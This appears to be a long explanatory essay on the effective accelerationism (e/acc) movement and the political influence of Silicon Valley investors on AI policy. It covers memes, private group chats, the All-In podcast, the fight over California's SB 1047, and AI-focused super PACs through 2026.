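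E/acc's humour made it even harder to judge how seriously people meant the label. Verdon described the movement's tone as "meta-irony", in which outsiders can't tell whether the speaker is serious. This let people try the label and drop it without embarrassment.

### A nightclub and a boardroom

By 2023, the movement's followers were also meeting offline, at parties and hackathons. Roose describes its "coming-out bash", held in November, a few hours after OpenAI's conference for developers. Hundreds of people packed into a three-storey San Francisco nightclub for the party, called "Keep AI Open", where Grimes played a DJ set. One banner read "Accelerate or Die". Another showed a neural network above the words "Come and Take It", a slogan used in American gun-rights campaigns.

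The party's name was a dig at companies that keep their models closed, and OpenAI was the obvious example. In the March Space, Beff Jezos had accused OpenAI of wanting to design AI from the top down. But less than two weeks after the party, many accelerationists sided with OpenAI's chief executive.

On November 17 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, but he returned within a week. Truthdig reports that the media framed the episode as a fight between effective altruists who wanted to slow AI and accelerationists who wanted to speed it up. That framing was too simple, because the board's statement did not mention the speed of AI development, and Altman had told the Senate that spring that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent problems. His best-known contact with e/acc was a joking reply, "you cannot out-accelerate me",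 to Beff Jezos.

The story was still useful for recruitment. The quarrel had mostly concerned distant futures, but now readers could picture a few cautious directors nearly wrecking a successful company. They could pick a side by adding a suffix to their profile names, as Andreessen advertised with his "E/acc!" post that weekend. The crisis plausibly brought in supporters, but this remains a guess without counts of profiles from before and after it.

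The crisis also moved the argument away from open models. The adversary at the nightclub had been a corporation that might keep AI to itself, but during the crisis it became a philosophical movement with seats on a board. An investor who owned shares in a closed AI company could criticize that movement much more comfortably than a corporation that kept AI to itself.

### Forbes names Verdon

The movement had grown through Spaces, where Verdon spoke as Beff Jezos, and his voice there helped reporters identify him. Before *Forbes* named him in December 2023, its reporters compared Jezos's voice with recordings of Verdon's talks. According to Verdon, they also searched company filings and his private Facebook account, and contacted his investors. He then confirmed his identity because, he said, "they had me cornered".

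Verdon objected that anonymity lets people judge an idea on its merits and protects anyone who criticises powerful companies. He believed that AI executives "really cared" what his community thought of their plans, and feared that they would now know where to apply pressure. The case for naming him was that the pseudonym had hidden a financial interest. Verdon's chip company, Extropic, had raised about $14 million. Before December, readers of Beff Jezos's attacks on AI regulation could not have known that the writer's business stood to gain from an AI boom.

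The unmasking does not seem to have hurt the movement. Roose thought it removed some of the mystique but did not dampen followers' enthusiasm. Verdon recalled that he had just reached 50,000 followers when the reporters approached him, and Santiago Cortés, writing shortly after the article, gives 67,100. If both figures are right, his audience grew by about a third in a short time, though some of the new followers were surely curious or hostile. He also became much easier to interview. He and Bayeslord gave their side in Upstream's podcast episode *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023), released on December 8, and Fortune (2023) noted later that month how openly Verdon was now speaking.

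### What the founders wanted the memes to do

Verdon described his methods most fully to Fridman. He thought social media algorithms were amplifying pessimism about technology, so he set out to "engineer a movement of viral optimism". He and his friends made what he called "high memetic fitness packets", jokes that carried a serious idea and were designed to be copied. He said the humor was deliberate camouflage against people who cared about their status, because "it's very hard to argue with a cartoon frog". He also said the movement was "trying to polarize the tech ecosystem", on the theory that pulling opinion hard in one direction would eventually lead to a better balance.

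In the same interview, Fridman uses the phrase "memetic optimism virus" and credits it to Beff Jezos, and Verdon replies without disputing it. Roose quotes Verdon putting the aim more simply in another Space earlier that year, when he said he wanted an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes".

Founders have a reason to say they planned their success, and these statements came after the movement had succeeded. They don't fit well with Bayeslord's account of an accident or Verdon's admission that the first announcement was partly a joke. Most likely, the group noticed what people shared and then made more of it. Verdon clearly intended the memes to spread, but that doesn't mean he directed the people who repeated them, and he told Fridman that he shouldn't control e/acc.

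The strategy also had drawbacks. In a Space in March 2023, Grimes, who was friendly with the movement, warned the founders, "You are freaking people out." She thought they were alarming non-profits into campaigning for regulation. In October, Ezra Klein made a similar criticism in a New York Times column that Fortune quotes, arguing that people treated with contempt will turn against growth.

### Hyperstition

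Verdon's confidence in memes depends on the idea of hyperstition, a belief that helps to make itself true. The word blends "hype" and "superstition". *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) traces the idea to Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, which he helped to found at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land defined hyperstition in 2015 as the "experimental (techno)science of self-fulfilling prophecies". He thought capitalism was especially sensitive to it because confidence moves markets.

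In Verdon's version, people who expect a bad future stop trying to build a better one, so the future turns out worse. A good future becomes more likely when people expect it and believe they can affect it, because they start companies, invest and help each other. The investor Joe Lonsdale gives a milder version without the jargon in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. He argues that inspiring science fiction came before the space age, that societies work towards the stories they tell, and that e/acc is the "antidote" to decades of dystopian stories.

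This is plausible where an outcome depends on what people expect. If investors believe that AI will boom, they pay for data centres and chips, and the spending helps produce the boom. A bank run works the same way in reverse. But many questions about AI do not depend on expectations. Whether engineers can control a particular system depends on how it works, and believing it is safe does not make it safer. Optimism could even increase the danger by persuading a company to test less.

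Hyperstition also makes evidence of e/acc's own spread harder to judge. Lonsdale introduces the movement by asking why it is "going viral among tech's elite". People like to join what others are joining, so a supporter who says the movement is spreading also promotes it. Such claims need to be checked against independent numbers.

### What the numbers can show

The available numbers are poor. Roose, The New Atlantis and Know Your Meme all describe e/acc's growth without counting its supporters. What they and others offer instead are figures for single posts and accounts:

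| Date | What the figure covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, 2022 | Joke design for an e/acc flag | 211 likes |
| October 17, 2022 | Post mocking e/acc's aims | 214 likes |
| January 30, 2023 | Joke video in favour of e/acc | 417,400 views, 1,109 likes |
| March 8, 2023 | Grimes's post asking e/acc to support far more alignment research | 763,300 views, 4,206 likes |
| March 10, 2023 | Joke about an engineer who goes from LessWrong to e/acc within a week | 178,500 views, 1,190 likes |
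| Late 2023 | Beff Jezos's followers, by Verdon's recollection | 50,000 |
| December 2023 | Beff Jezos's followers, according to Santiago Cortés | 67,100 |

Know Your Meme's editors chose these posts as examples, not as a representative sample, so the figures do not establish the rapid growth they seem to show in early 2023. Grimes already had an enormous audience, and ChatGPT had meanwhile made arguments about AI in general more popular. A view means only that X displayed the post to someone. The most-viewed post in the table was also a call for the movement to change.

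Evidence about who the supporters were is no better. The New Atlantis mentions an informal Twitter poll in which effective accelerationists split roughly evenly between left and right, but only people who saw the poll and chose to answer took part. An even split would be interesting because the movement's best-known admirers later backed Trump. Daniel Bashir, a machine learning engineer interviewed by Santiago Cortés, noticed the label on more and more profiles during 2023. He was probably right that it was spreading, but he was describing only his own feed.

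This evidence doesn't show how many people used the label, when its use peaked, or whether Andreessen's adoption caused others to follow. A proper test would save the profiles of a fixed group of technology accounts every month and record who added "e/acc" and whom they already followed. If adoption jumped among Andreessen's followers just after he changed his profile, but not among similar users who didn't follow him, that would be decent evidence of his influence. Web search data would be less useful because critics and journalists also look up unfamiliar words.

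The label began in a conversation among friends. Within about 18 months, leading investors, the head of OpenAI and the national press were familiar with it. President Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, also publicly warned against the movement's approach to AI in the week that *Forbes* named Verdon.

### The label after 2023

By early 2024 the founders' message was no longer new. AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024) records a nearly three-hour Space from February 4. The Space was meant to introduce the movement to a bigger audience than usual, but one speaker said near the start that people "are starting to hear the message or have heard it before".

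Verdon kept using the e/acc name after his unmasking, and a year later, in December 2024, he explained it to Reason in an interview whose title was a question about a "Second Amendment for AI". The following February, the writer Jules Evans (2025) credited e/acc with bringing accelerationism to influential people in Silicon Valley, and a16z devoted a podcast to the subject in August. Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an undated interview recorded for the documentary *Machine God*, introduces Verdon as the movement's founder and has chapters on hyperstition and on "Accelerate or Die", the slogan from the nightclub.

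Writers on politics often preferred the plainer word "accelerationist", as Basu did in 2026. That word includes people who never used the suffix, and it makes more sense to readers who don't follow technology on X. A few examples aren't enough to show whether the label became rarer in 2025 and 2026. If it did, supporters may have lost interest, or people who now had access to the White House may no longer have needed the label to find each other.

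## Private group chats and podcasts

The founders of e/acc made their case publicly in X Spaces. Many of the investors who later shaped AI policy also talked in private group chats on WhatsApp and Signal. Semafor editor Ben Smith spoke to roughly 20 participants for *The group chats that changed America* (Smith, 2025). He concluded that these chats, which revolved mainly around Marc Andreessen and his circle, did more than any other forum to shift Silicon Valley toward Donald Trump.

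### Who set up the chats

The two main organisers were Sriram Krishnan, later a White House adviser on AI, and the entrepreneur Erik Torenberg. In April 2020, Andreessen published "It's Time to Build", an essay calling for a revival of American industry. People discussed it on Clubhouse, a live audio app where Krishnan was trying to build communities. The two men have told friends that they wanted to recreate the early days of Hacker News, a message board popular with programmers, and settled on group chats. Krishnan started a WhatsApp group called Build with a dozen prominent people from Silicon Valley. Within a year he had launched dozens more, including some on AI.

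Torenberg separately founded technology chats on WhatsApp and more political ones on Signal. a16z hired him in April 2025. Smith describes four chats in some detail:

| Chat | Start | Members | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Spring 2020 | A dozen leading Silicon Valley figures, chosen by Krishnan | Krishnan used it as the model for many others |
| Everything Is Fine | Summer 2020 | Andreessen, the conservative activist Chris Rufo, and liberal writers who had signed an open letter in *Harper's* | Broke up in July 2021 |
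| A right-wing group whose name kept changing | May 2022 | Eight to ten people picked by the writer Richard Hanania at Andreessen's request, including Torenberg; later the broadcaster Tucker Carlson | Hanania left in June 2023 and the others carried on |
| Chatham House | Summer 2024 | About 300 people invited by Torenberg and others, from the economist Larry Summers to the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro | Carlson and two investors left in April 2025 |

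The organisers' own statements broadly support this account. Before he joined the government, Krishnan wrote in *group chats rule the world* (Krishnan, 2024) that most of the interesting conversations in technology now took place in private chats. In early 2025, Andreessen discussed these chats at length on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Marc Andreessen*) and compared them to samizdat, the writing that Soviet dissidents secretly copied and shared.

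### Invitations and disappearing messages

In *Group chats rule the world*, Krishnan advises hosts to act like gardeners, bringing in new members and removing people who haven't contributed for a while. He thinks groups of more than 100 rarely last, so Torenberg's Chatham House was far larger than he would have recommended. Members also start side chats to get away from people who annoy them, which Krishnan considers a sign of a healthy group.

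He writes that most groups follow the Chatham House rule and expel anyone who breaks it. The rule lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Members can therefore take an argument from a chat and post it on X without saying where it came from.

Signal can delete messages after as little as 30 seconds. Andreessen told Fridman that he usually chose seven days because he fell behind on his reading, while friends thought anything over a day was too risky. Sometimes someone switched to five minutes before sending something inflammatory. Members wanted messages to disappear because they feared public shaming for unpopular opinions, especially in 2020, and because they distrusted journalists.

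Very little of the record of these chats survives. Hanania's phone kept only the joke names that Andreessen had given their group, such as "Biden 2024 Reelect Committee" and "Journalism Deniers and Richard". Smith had to rely mostly on the memories of people, some of whom had left on bad terms.

### What members say it did to their politics

The first chats rarely mentioned Trump. Executives complained about employees who wanted company statements on race and transgender rights, and they discussed how to defeat Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's progressive district attorney.

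The group chat Everything Is Fine brought technology investors together with liberals who also disliked online censorship. The alliance ended in July 2021, when two members, Kmele Foster and Thomas Chatterton Williams, co-wrote a *New York Times* article criticising new laws against teaching "critical race theory". The conservatives in the chat felt betrayed. One participant recalled Andreessen attacking Williams personally, and another recalled Andreessen proposing that everybody take a break from Signal.

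Rufo told Smith that he had used the chats "to radicalize tech elites", whom he saw as the right's most promising new partners. Hanania, a member of the 2022 group, said Andreessen "radicalized over time". When Hanania objected to Trump's false claims about the 2020 election, he felt the others did not want to hear it. He came to see the chat as a "vehicle for groupthink". A friend of Andreessen's replied that Hanania's politics had changed, not Andreessen's.

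Rufo's account shows what he hoped to achieve, and he has an incentive to exaggerate his success. Andreessen also had motives unrelated to the chats. Hetzner (2025), in *Leaked message show Marc Andreessen blasting elite colleges over DEI*, notes that he backed Trump partly because of the Biden administration's hostility to cryptocurrency, a field in which a16z was the leading investor. He might have done so without the group chats. *And then the Russian Apologists Left, Complaining about TDS*, an emptywheel blog post about the Semafor article, objects that Smith gives this network a unique importance while admitting that it is one of countless others. Smith does say that Trump's liberal opponents also coordinate on Signal.

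### From private agreement to public chorus

Andreessen explains how private opinion becomes public with a theory from *Private Truths, Public Lies*, by the social scientist Timur Kuran. Kuran describes "preference falsification", in which people hide what they believe, or profess what they don't, because honesty would hurt them, so nobody knows how many others agree. Once one person speaks up and comes to no harm, a second follows, then four, then eight, and an opinion that seemed marginal can turn out to be common.

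A private chat can start this process without anyone taking the first risk in public. Suppose ten investors dislike a proposed AI rule, but each will say so publicly only if he knows that three others agree. If they never discuss it, none of them will speak out. In a group chat they can learn in an afternoon that they agree, and all ten may post about it that week, although nobody has changed his mind or given an order.

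In the chats that Smith and Krishnan describe, the process would have four steps:

1. A member tries out an opinion in private, often as a joke. Andreessen told Fridman that humour lets the speaker deny having meant it, and that laughter, being involuntary, shows who agrees.
2. Other members respond, so everyone learns that the opinion is shared.
3. Several of them express it on X, in newsletters or on podcasts within days.
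4. Readers who can't see the chat believe that several people have reached the same conclusion separately.

The first two steps are well documented because participants describe them from experience. Krishnan compares a chat to the small club where a comedian tests material before a Netflix special. Torenberg says chats let people "build consensus" and feel that they are "not alone".

The evidence for the third step is weaker. Krishnan wrote that he had often watched ideas move from chats to X and then to mainstream discussion. The political journalist Mark Halperin told Smith that Trump's supporters used overlapping chats to share links, tactics and "ad hoc assignments", which sounds more like organisation than conversation. But neither Krishnan nor Smith matches a dated private message to a burst of public posts, so "within days" is an inference. It is plausible, since in 2023 worry about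 Silicon Valley Bank spread through WhatsApp groups and quickly became a run on the bank.

Williams, who was once in a group chat with Andreessen, is the best witness for the fourth step. He said that an outsider would "think everyone was arriving at conclusions independently", when a small group was actually talking to each other. He was guessing at what people outside the chats would think, but the guess is reasonable.

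Whether those outsiders are misled depends on what happened in the chat. They are right to count ten opinions if ten investors already held the same view and only discovered that they agreed, but they are counting too many if one member persuaded the other nine. Statistically, *n* opinions that correlate with each other by *r* carry as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, ten opinions carry as much information as 10 ÷ 5.5, or fewer than two, independent ones. Most of the messages that might show how the investors came to agree have disappeared.

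### What the chats show about AI

Most of this evidence is about general politics. Smith's sources remember arguments over race, censorship, elections, China and tariffs, and his article does not mention e/acc. The network was already about two years old when the e/acc founders chose their name. Andreessen's best-documented conversation with the founders, in March 2023, took place in a Twitter Space, not a private chat.

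Tiku's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen says colleges will ‘pay the price’ for DEI* (2025), in *The Washington Post*, reported on messages that Andreessen had sent to White House officials and technology leaders in May 2025. The messages came from a WhatsApp group that Trump officials used to discuss AI policy with technologists and academics, according to People of Color in Tech's *Billionaire Tech Investor And Trump Adviser Says Colleges Will ‘Pay The Price’* (2025), which summarises the *Post*'s reporting. The group was started in 2023 to connect investors with people who shared their interest in the open development of AI, and its members differed in their politics.

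The White House replied that officials took part in a personal capacity, that nobody discussed official policy there, and that Andreessen was not an official adviser to the president. The leaked messages that have been published concern universities and diversity programmes, so they can't settle the matter. Andreessen wanted the National Science Foundation, which funds research, to get "the bureaucratic death penalty".

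This shows that officials and investors had a private place to talk about AI, but not what they said. Agreement on open AI would be weak evidence of the chat's influence, since people joined because they already favoured open AI.

The circle was open to people with more cautious views. In his essay, Krishnan thanks Vitalik Buterin, whose d/acc was a criticism of indiscriminate acceleration, for reading a draft.

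### How much members disagreed

Participants defend the chats as places for honest argument, and some compare them to European salons. Torenberg said he began Chatham House as "a left-right exchange". The billionaire Mark Cuban, a Democrat, regularly argued with conservatives there. In April 2025 the investor Joe Lonsdale, who had helped to promote e/acc, accused the technologist Balaji Srinivasan of "insane CCP [Chinese Communist Party] thinking" for praising China's economic record. Rufo said Trump's tariffs that month also split the technology right.

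The disagreements were real but had limits. After Smith emailed the two men about their quarrel, both quickly posted on X that it was friendly. Lonsdale wrote that they "will always be on the same side against communists and lefty journalists". Two conservative members of Chatham House saw the group as a way to win over centrists who were curious about Trump. Another participant in the chats had noticed writers "bending toward the billionaires".

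Members also tended to leave when an argument went against them. Liberals dropped out of the earlier groups, as did Hanania. In Chatham House, Trump's supporters lost patience. David Sacks, by then the AI czar, called the group "worthless" because its loudest members were hostile to Trump, and asked Torenberg to create a new one "with just smart people". Such departures make a group more uniform. None of the quarrels that Smith reports was about AI regulation, so they don't show whether the defence holds on that subject.

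### *All-In* as a public channel

*All-In*, the podcast that Sacks and three other investors started in 2020, serves some of the same functions as the private chats, but in public. Sacks is the only host whom Smith places in a chat. He also discussed AI and crypto policy with Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Torenberg on a16z's podcast in 2025, and the firm reposted the conversation as *David Sacks on AI, Crypto, and America's Technology Future* (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2026).

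The show helped bring Sacks into government. He said he had never expected to take a government job until Trump came on *All-In* in 2024, according to Fortune's *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025). Once he was in the White House, his co-hosts gained unusual access to it. They interviewed the treasury and commerce secretaries in March 2025 and two more cabinet members two months later, and in September they posted a private tour of the Oval Office with Trump, according to *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a New York Times investigation of Sacks's overlapping interests. The investigation puts the podcast's audience at six million downloads a month.

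Listeners therefore heard an official discuss his own policies with his friends. In May 2025, for example, Sacks used the show to promote a deal he had negotiated to send American AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. He did this openly, whereas people reading X can't know what members of a private chat agreed on before posting. But an interviewer who is also the official's business partner has little reason to ask him hard questions.

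The hosts have grown closer to the administration since then. Friedberg sits on PCAST, and Basu notes that Palihapitiya was mentioned in September 2026 for the AI czar post that later went to Clayton. Brad Gerstner, a frequent stand-in host, helped conceive the administration's "Trump Accounts". Jason Calacanis, the exception, often criticises Trump over Iran and inflation, but he shares his co-hosts' belief that AI is revolutionary. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, told Basu that Trump listens to a variety of experts and that his open line to technology leaders has widened America's lead.

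### The White House event of July 2025

Sacks and Krishnan produced the administration's AI Action Plan. The administration presented it on July 23, 2025, at "Winning the AI Race", a live podcast event in Washington.

Sacks first planned for *All-In* to host the event alone. The New York Times saw a proposal to charge sponsors $1 million each for access to a private reception and other events. Two people with knowledge of the episode said that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, stepped in because she did not want the administration to appear to endorse the podcast's brand. Sacks then brought in the Hill and Valley Forum, a group of legislators and technology investors, as co-host. His spokeswoman said that the reception never took place, that *All-In* lost money on the event, and that claims of a conflict of interest were false.

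Sacks opened the event and left his co-hosts to interview Vice President JD Vance, Michael Kratsios and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Goldman saw several hundred people stand and cheer for Vance. Friedberg told the audience that AI was "not destroying jobs" and blamed the media for a false narrative. In Speak AI's machine-generated transcript, *Winning the AI Race*, one speaker credits the whole event to "our bestie, David Sacks".

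At the event, the government let an official's friends present and question its policy in front of executives whose companies stood to gain from it. Wiles's intervention shows that some people in the White House were also uneasy about this. The plan was finished by then, so the event is not evidence that the podcast shaped it.

### The *All-In* episode and summit of September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, drew wide attention in Washington with warnings about AI safety. Basu reports that the *All-In* hosts spent much of their next episode portraying the reaction as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. Three days later, on September 14, Huang took a call from Trump while speaking at the podcast's annual summit, and Trump told the audience that fears of AI catastrophe were a "hoax". That day, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their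 tech is safe*, Sacks called the alarm "a panic". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that by September 16 he was suggesting that Coxon's resignation had also been "orchestrated".

The public statements are easy to trace because each has a date. The hosts were repeating a familiar argument when it had become useful, which explains the statements more simply than a hidden chat would. Sacks had been making the same accusation since his "Doomer Industrial Complex" remarks of November 2025, and an August 2026 episode listed on All-In's website had already covered regulatory capture and the "AI doom narrative".

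They did not all agree, either. In the August episode, Palihapitiya questioned the warnings while Friedberg discussed safety and transparency. At the summit, Huang acknowledged Coxon's courage but complained that the panic presented a false choice (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*). Other technology executives were calling for stronger safeguards at the time (Compton, 2026, *Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang during summit*).

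Trump made the argument at the podcast's own summit three days after the episode. He may well have heard it from Sacks, who had direct access to him, without ever listening to the show.

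## Lobbying and election money

In December 2023, two months after Marc Andreessen published his manifesto, Ben Horowitz announced on a16z's website that the firm would start giving money to politicians. Karpf (2024) writes in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* that the money was for "techno-optimist" candidates, a term Andreessen used for his own philosophy. Karpf adds that a16z had put nearly $50 million into political committees by the following July.

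Most of this early money, however, went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. Fairshake spent $10 million against Representative Katie Porter of California and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York in their primaries. AI investors later copied its methods and hired its spokesman.

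### The Little Tech agenda

The firm explained what it wanted on July 5, 2024. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, use "Little Tech" to mean start-ups, as opposed to the large incumbents known as Big Tech. They call bad government policy the biggest threat that start-ups face, and they make six complaints about Washington:

- Regulators use investigations and threats to hobble crypto companies.
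- Regulators are starting to do the same to AI.
- Regulators press banks to drop start-ups and founders they dislike.
- Regulators stop large companies from buying start-ups.
- The government buys defence and intelligence technology mainly from big incumbents.
- The Biden administration has proposed a tax on unrealised capital gains, meaning the rise in value of assets that the owner has not yet sold.

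Only one of the six is about AI. The complaint about acquisitions fits badly with the rest of the essay, in which big companies try to stifle small ones. But it makes sense for a venture capital firm, which often gets its money back when a larger company buys a start-up it funded. Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, one of the largest incumbents.

The essay repeats the argument Andreessen made to the e/acc founders in March 2023, that slow growth turns politics into a fight over who gets what, though it never mentions e/acc or thermodynamics. He and Horowitz say they will act on this argument by supporting politicians who support Little Tech, opposing those who oppose it, and working with anyone in between, "regardless of party and regardless of their positions on other issues".

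A rule like this gives a donor more power than general enthusiasm for technology does. A legislator who likes start-ups but has doubts about AI now knows that one vote could lead donors to spend millions of dollars for or against her. The name helped too, because a request for lighter regulation sounds better from small companies than from their investors.

### California's SB 1047

a16z and Y Combinator were already fighting a bill in California. State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, it covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, along with expensive modified versions of them. Developers of these models would have had to:

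- write, follow and publish a safety plan
- be able to shut the model down
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours

The bill also protected employees who reported dangers, and it allowed the attorney general to sue.

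In June 2024 Y Combinator circulated a letter of opposition for start-up founders to sign. Wiener replied to Y Combinator and a16z in an open letter on July 1, accusing them of spreading inaccurate claims. Three of the disputed claims can be checked against the bill's text.

Y Combinator's letter warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software, a claim Wiener rightly called false. The bill did contain a criminal penalty at the time, because it required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But perjury in California means wilfully making a statement one knows to be false, so a developer who made an honest mistake about misuse would not have committed it. Wiener removed the perjury provision in August anyway.

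Opponents also said the bill would burden start-ups. This was a fair worry about the first draft, which covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, whatever it cost. Such performance gets cheaper every year, so a small company's model might eventually have been covered. Wiener added the $100 million threshold in June, and after that hardly any start-up could have fallen under the bill directly.

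The third claim was that the shutdown rule amounted to a ban on open models, because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. This was also wrong, because the amended text required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. Opponents had a better argument about the duty of care, which extended to many modified versions of a model. A company that releases its weights cannot stop strangers from stripping out the safeguards, so Meta might have responded by keeping its best models closed, which would have hurt start-ups that depended on them. The text supports this concern, although nobody could say how likely that outcome was.

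The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He wrote in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He did agree with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

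Investors such as a16z and Y Combinator certainly helped make founders afraid of the bill, but it is much less clear whether they changed the result. They had warned that the bill would reach too many developers, while Newsom faulted it for covering too few. He may not have given his real reasons, however, and his message also mentioned how many leading AI companies are based in California. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill. Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, and Anthropic told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

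### Why Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump

Horowitz and Andreessen announced their support for Trump on their podcast on July 16, 2024, eleven days after they published the agenda. In *Trump Vs. Biden*, they compared the candidates on crypto, AI and taxes, and said Trump was the best choice for Little Tech (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). Their written complaints about the Biden administration show that they felt strongly about each subject.

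Biden had proposed a minimum tax of 25%, counting unrealised gains as income, for people worth more than $100 million. Andreessen and Horowitz wrote that the proposal "would absolutely kill both startups and the venture capital industry". They feared that founders with valuable shares but little cash would have to sell parts of their companies to pay the tax. Biden's Treasury had already proposed letting people defer much of it, for a charge, if their wealth was mostly in assets they couldn't easily sell. "Absolutely kill" was therefore an exaggeration, though the tax would have cost the two men a good deal personally.

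On crypto, they accused regulators of "brute force investigations, prosecutions, intimidation, and threats". In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission had sued Coinbase, a crypto exchange in which a16z had invested. The commission's chairman, Gary Gensler, answered such criticism by saying that most crypto tokens were securities and that the companies were breaking existing law.

The complaint about AI depends mostly on what happened at a private meeting. Andreessen told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in January 2025 that he and Horowitz had met senior White House staff in May 2024. He said the officials told them that two or three large companies would develop AI under close government control, and that start-ups would have no place in it.

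Former Biden officials have disputed this account, and the administration's published policies do not fit it well. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on their largest training runs but did not require licences. In July 2024, two weeks after the endorsement, his Commerce Department advised against restricting open models for the time being. The officials may have predicted that high costs would leave only a few companies able to compete, and Andreessen may have mistaken that prediction for a plan, but no public record of the meeting settles the question.

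AI was at most one of several reasons, and the others were financial. Horowitz wasn't especially attached to the Republicans. In October 2024 he told staff that he and his wife would also give to groups supporting Kamala Harris, a friend of theirs.

Silicon Valley as a whole did not follow them. Brice (2024) found that the largest technology donors of the previous four years were Reid Hoffman and Dustin Moskovitz, who had each given more than $55 million to Democrats. Moskovitz is also one of the main funders of effective altruism.

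### Leading the Future

Andreessen and Horowitz applied the crypto model to AI after Trump took office. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million raised or pledged. The group supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). According to Citation Needed, Josh Vlasto leads the group and is also a spokesman for Fairshake. He works with the Republican strategist Zac Moffatt.

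The largest donors include Andreessen and Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who together gave at least $25 million. NOTUS also lists the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. Lonsdale had promoted e/acc on his podcast, and Andreessen had used the label. Ordinary business interest is enough to explain the other donors' contributions. By this point the alliance extended beyond "Little Tech", since OpenAI is one of the companies a start-up would most fear.

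The network has one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. It also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. Published totals differ so much partly because the network's own announcements include the nonprofit's money, while election filings cover only the super PACs. Spending trackers also differ in which groups they include.

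| What the figure covers | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Money that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by April 2026 | Axios | Over $140 million |
| Money raised by its three super PACs by July 2026 | Citation Needed | $75.8 million |
| Spending by those three super PACs on races by July 2026 | Citation Needed | $24.7 million |
| Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors on all sides before the midterms | Campaign Legal Center | Over $180 million |
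| Spending by all AI super PACs in the 2026 cycle, according to the news site Transformer's tracker | Gage | $72.3 million |
| The same, according to Molly White's Tech Influence Watch | Stan | $79 million |

The network mostly backed candidates in party primaries. In a district that one party always wins, the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress, and few people vote in it, so the same amount of money can influence a larger share of voters. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that three Republicans the network supported, two in Texas and one in North Carolina, won their nominations in March. One of them, Jessica Steinmann, had received $500,000 in support. In Illinois, the network spent over $1 million on the Democrat Melissa Bean, according to Fox News.

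Voters heard little about AI from this spending. In the Illinois primaries, AI and crypto groups ran advertisements that promised to fight Trump and support liberal policies, and Fortune (2026) found that the advertisements only occasionally alluded to either industry. The groups evidently did not expect accelerationism to win votes in a Democratic primary. They were spending to earn the gratitude of future legislators, and perhaps to make others cautious, without having to change public opinion.

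The nonprofit Build American AI did try to change opinions. In May 2026 WIRED reported that it had used outside vendors to recruit social media influencers. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, says the influencers were "left-of-center" and published undisclosed advertisements on TikTok and Instagram. This is an opponent's summary, written in heated language. If the reporting is right, though, this is the clearest case so far of a coordinated campaign that hid its sponsor, because viewers would have taken paid messages for the influencers' own opinions.

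Leading the Future's finances are also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

### The safety-minded groups

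The main rival network, Public First, began a few months later. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, wants states to keep the power to regulate AI, legal protection for whistleblowers, and a requirement that companies tell the authorities about advanced models in advance (The Texas Tribune, 2026). It also works in both parties, and in July 2026 it announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

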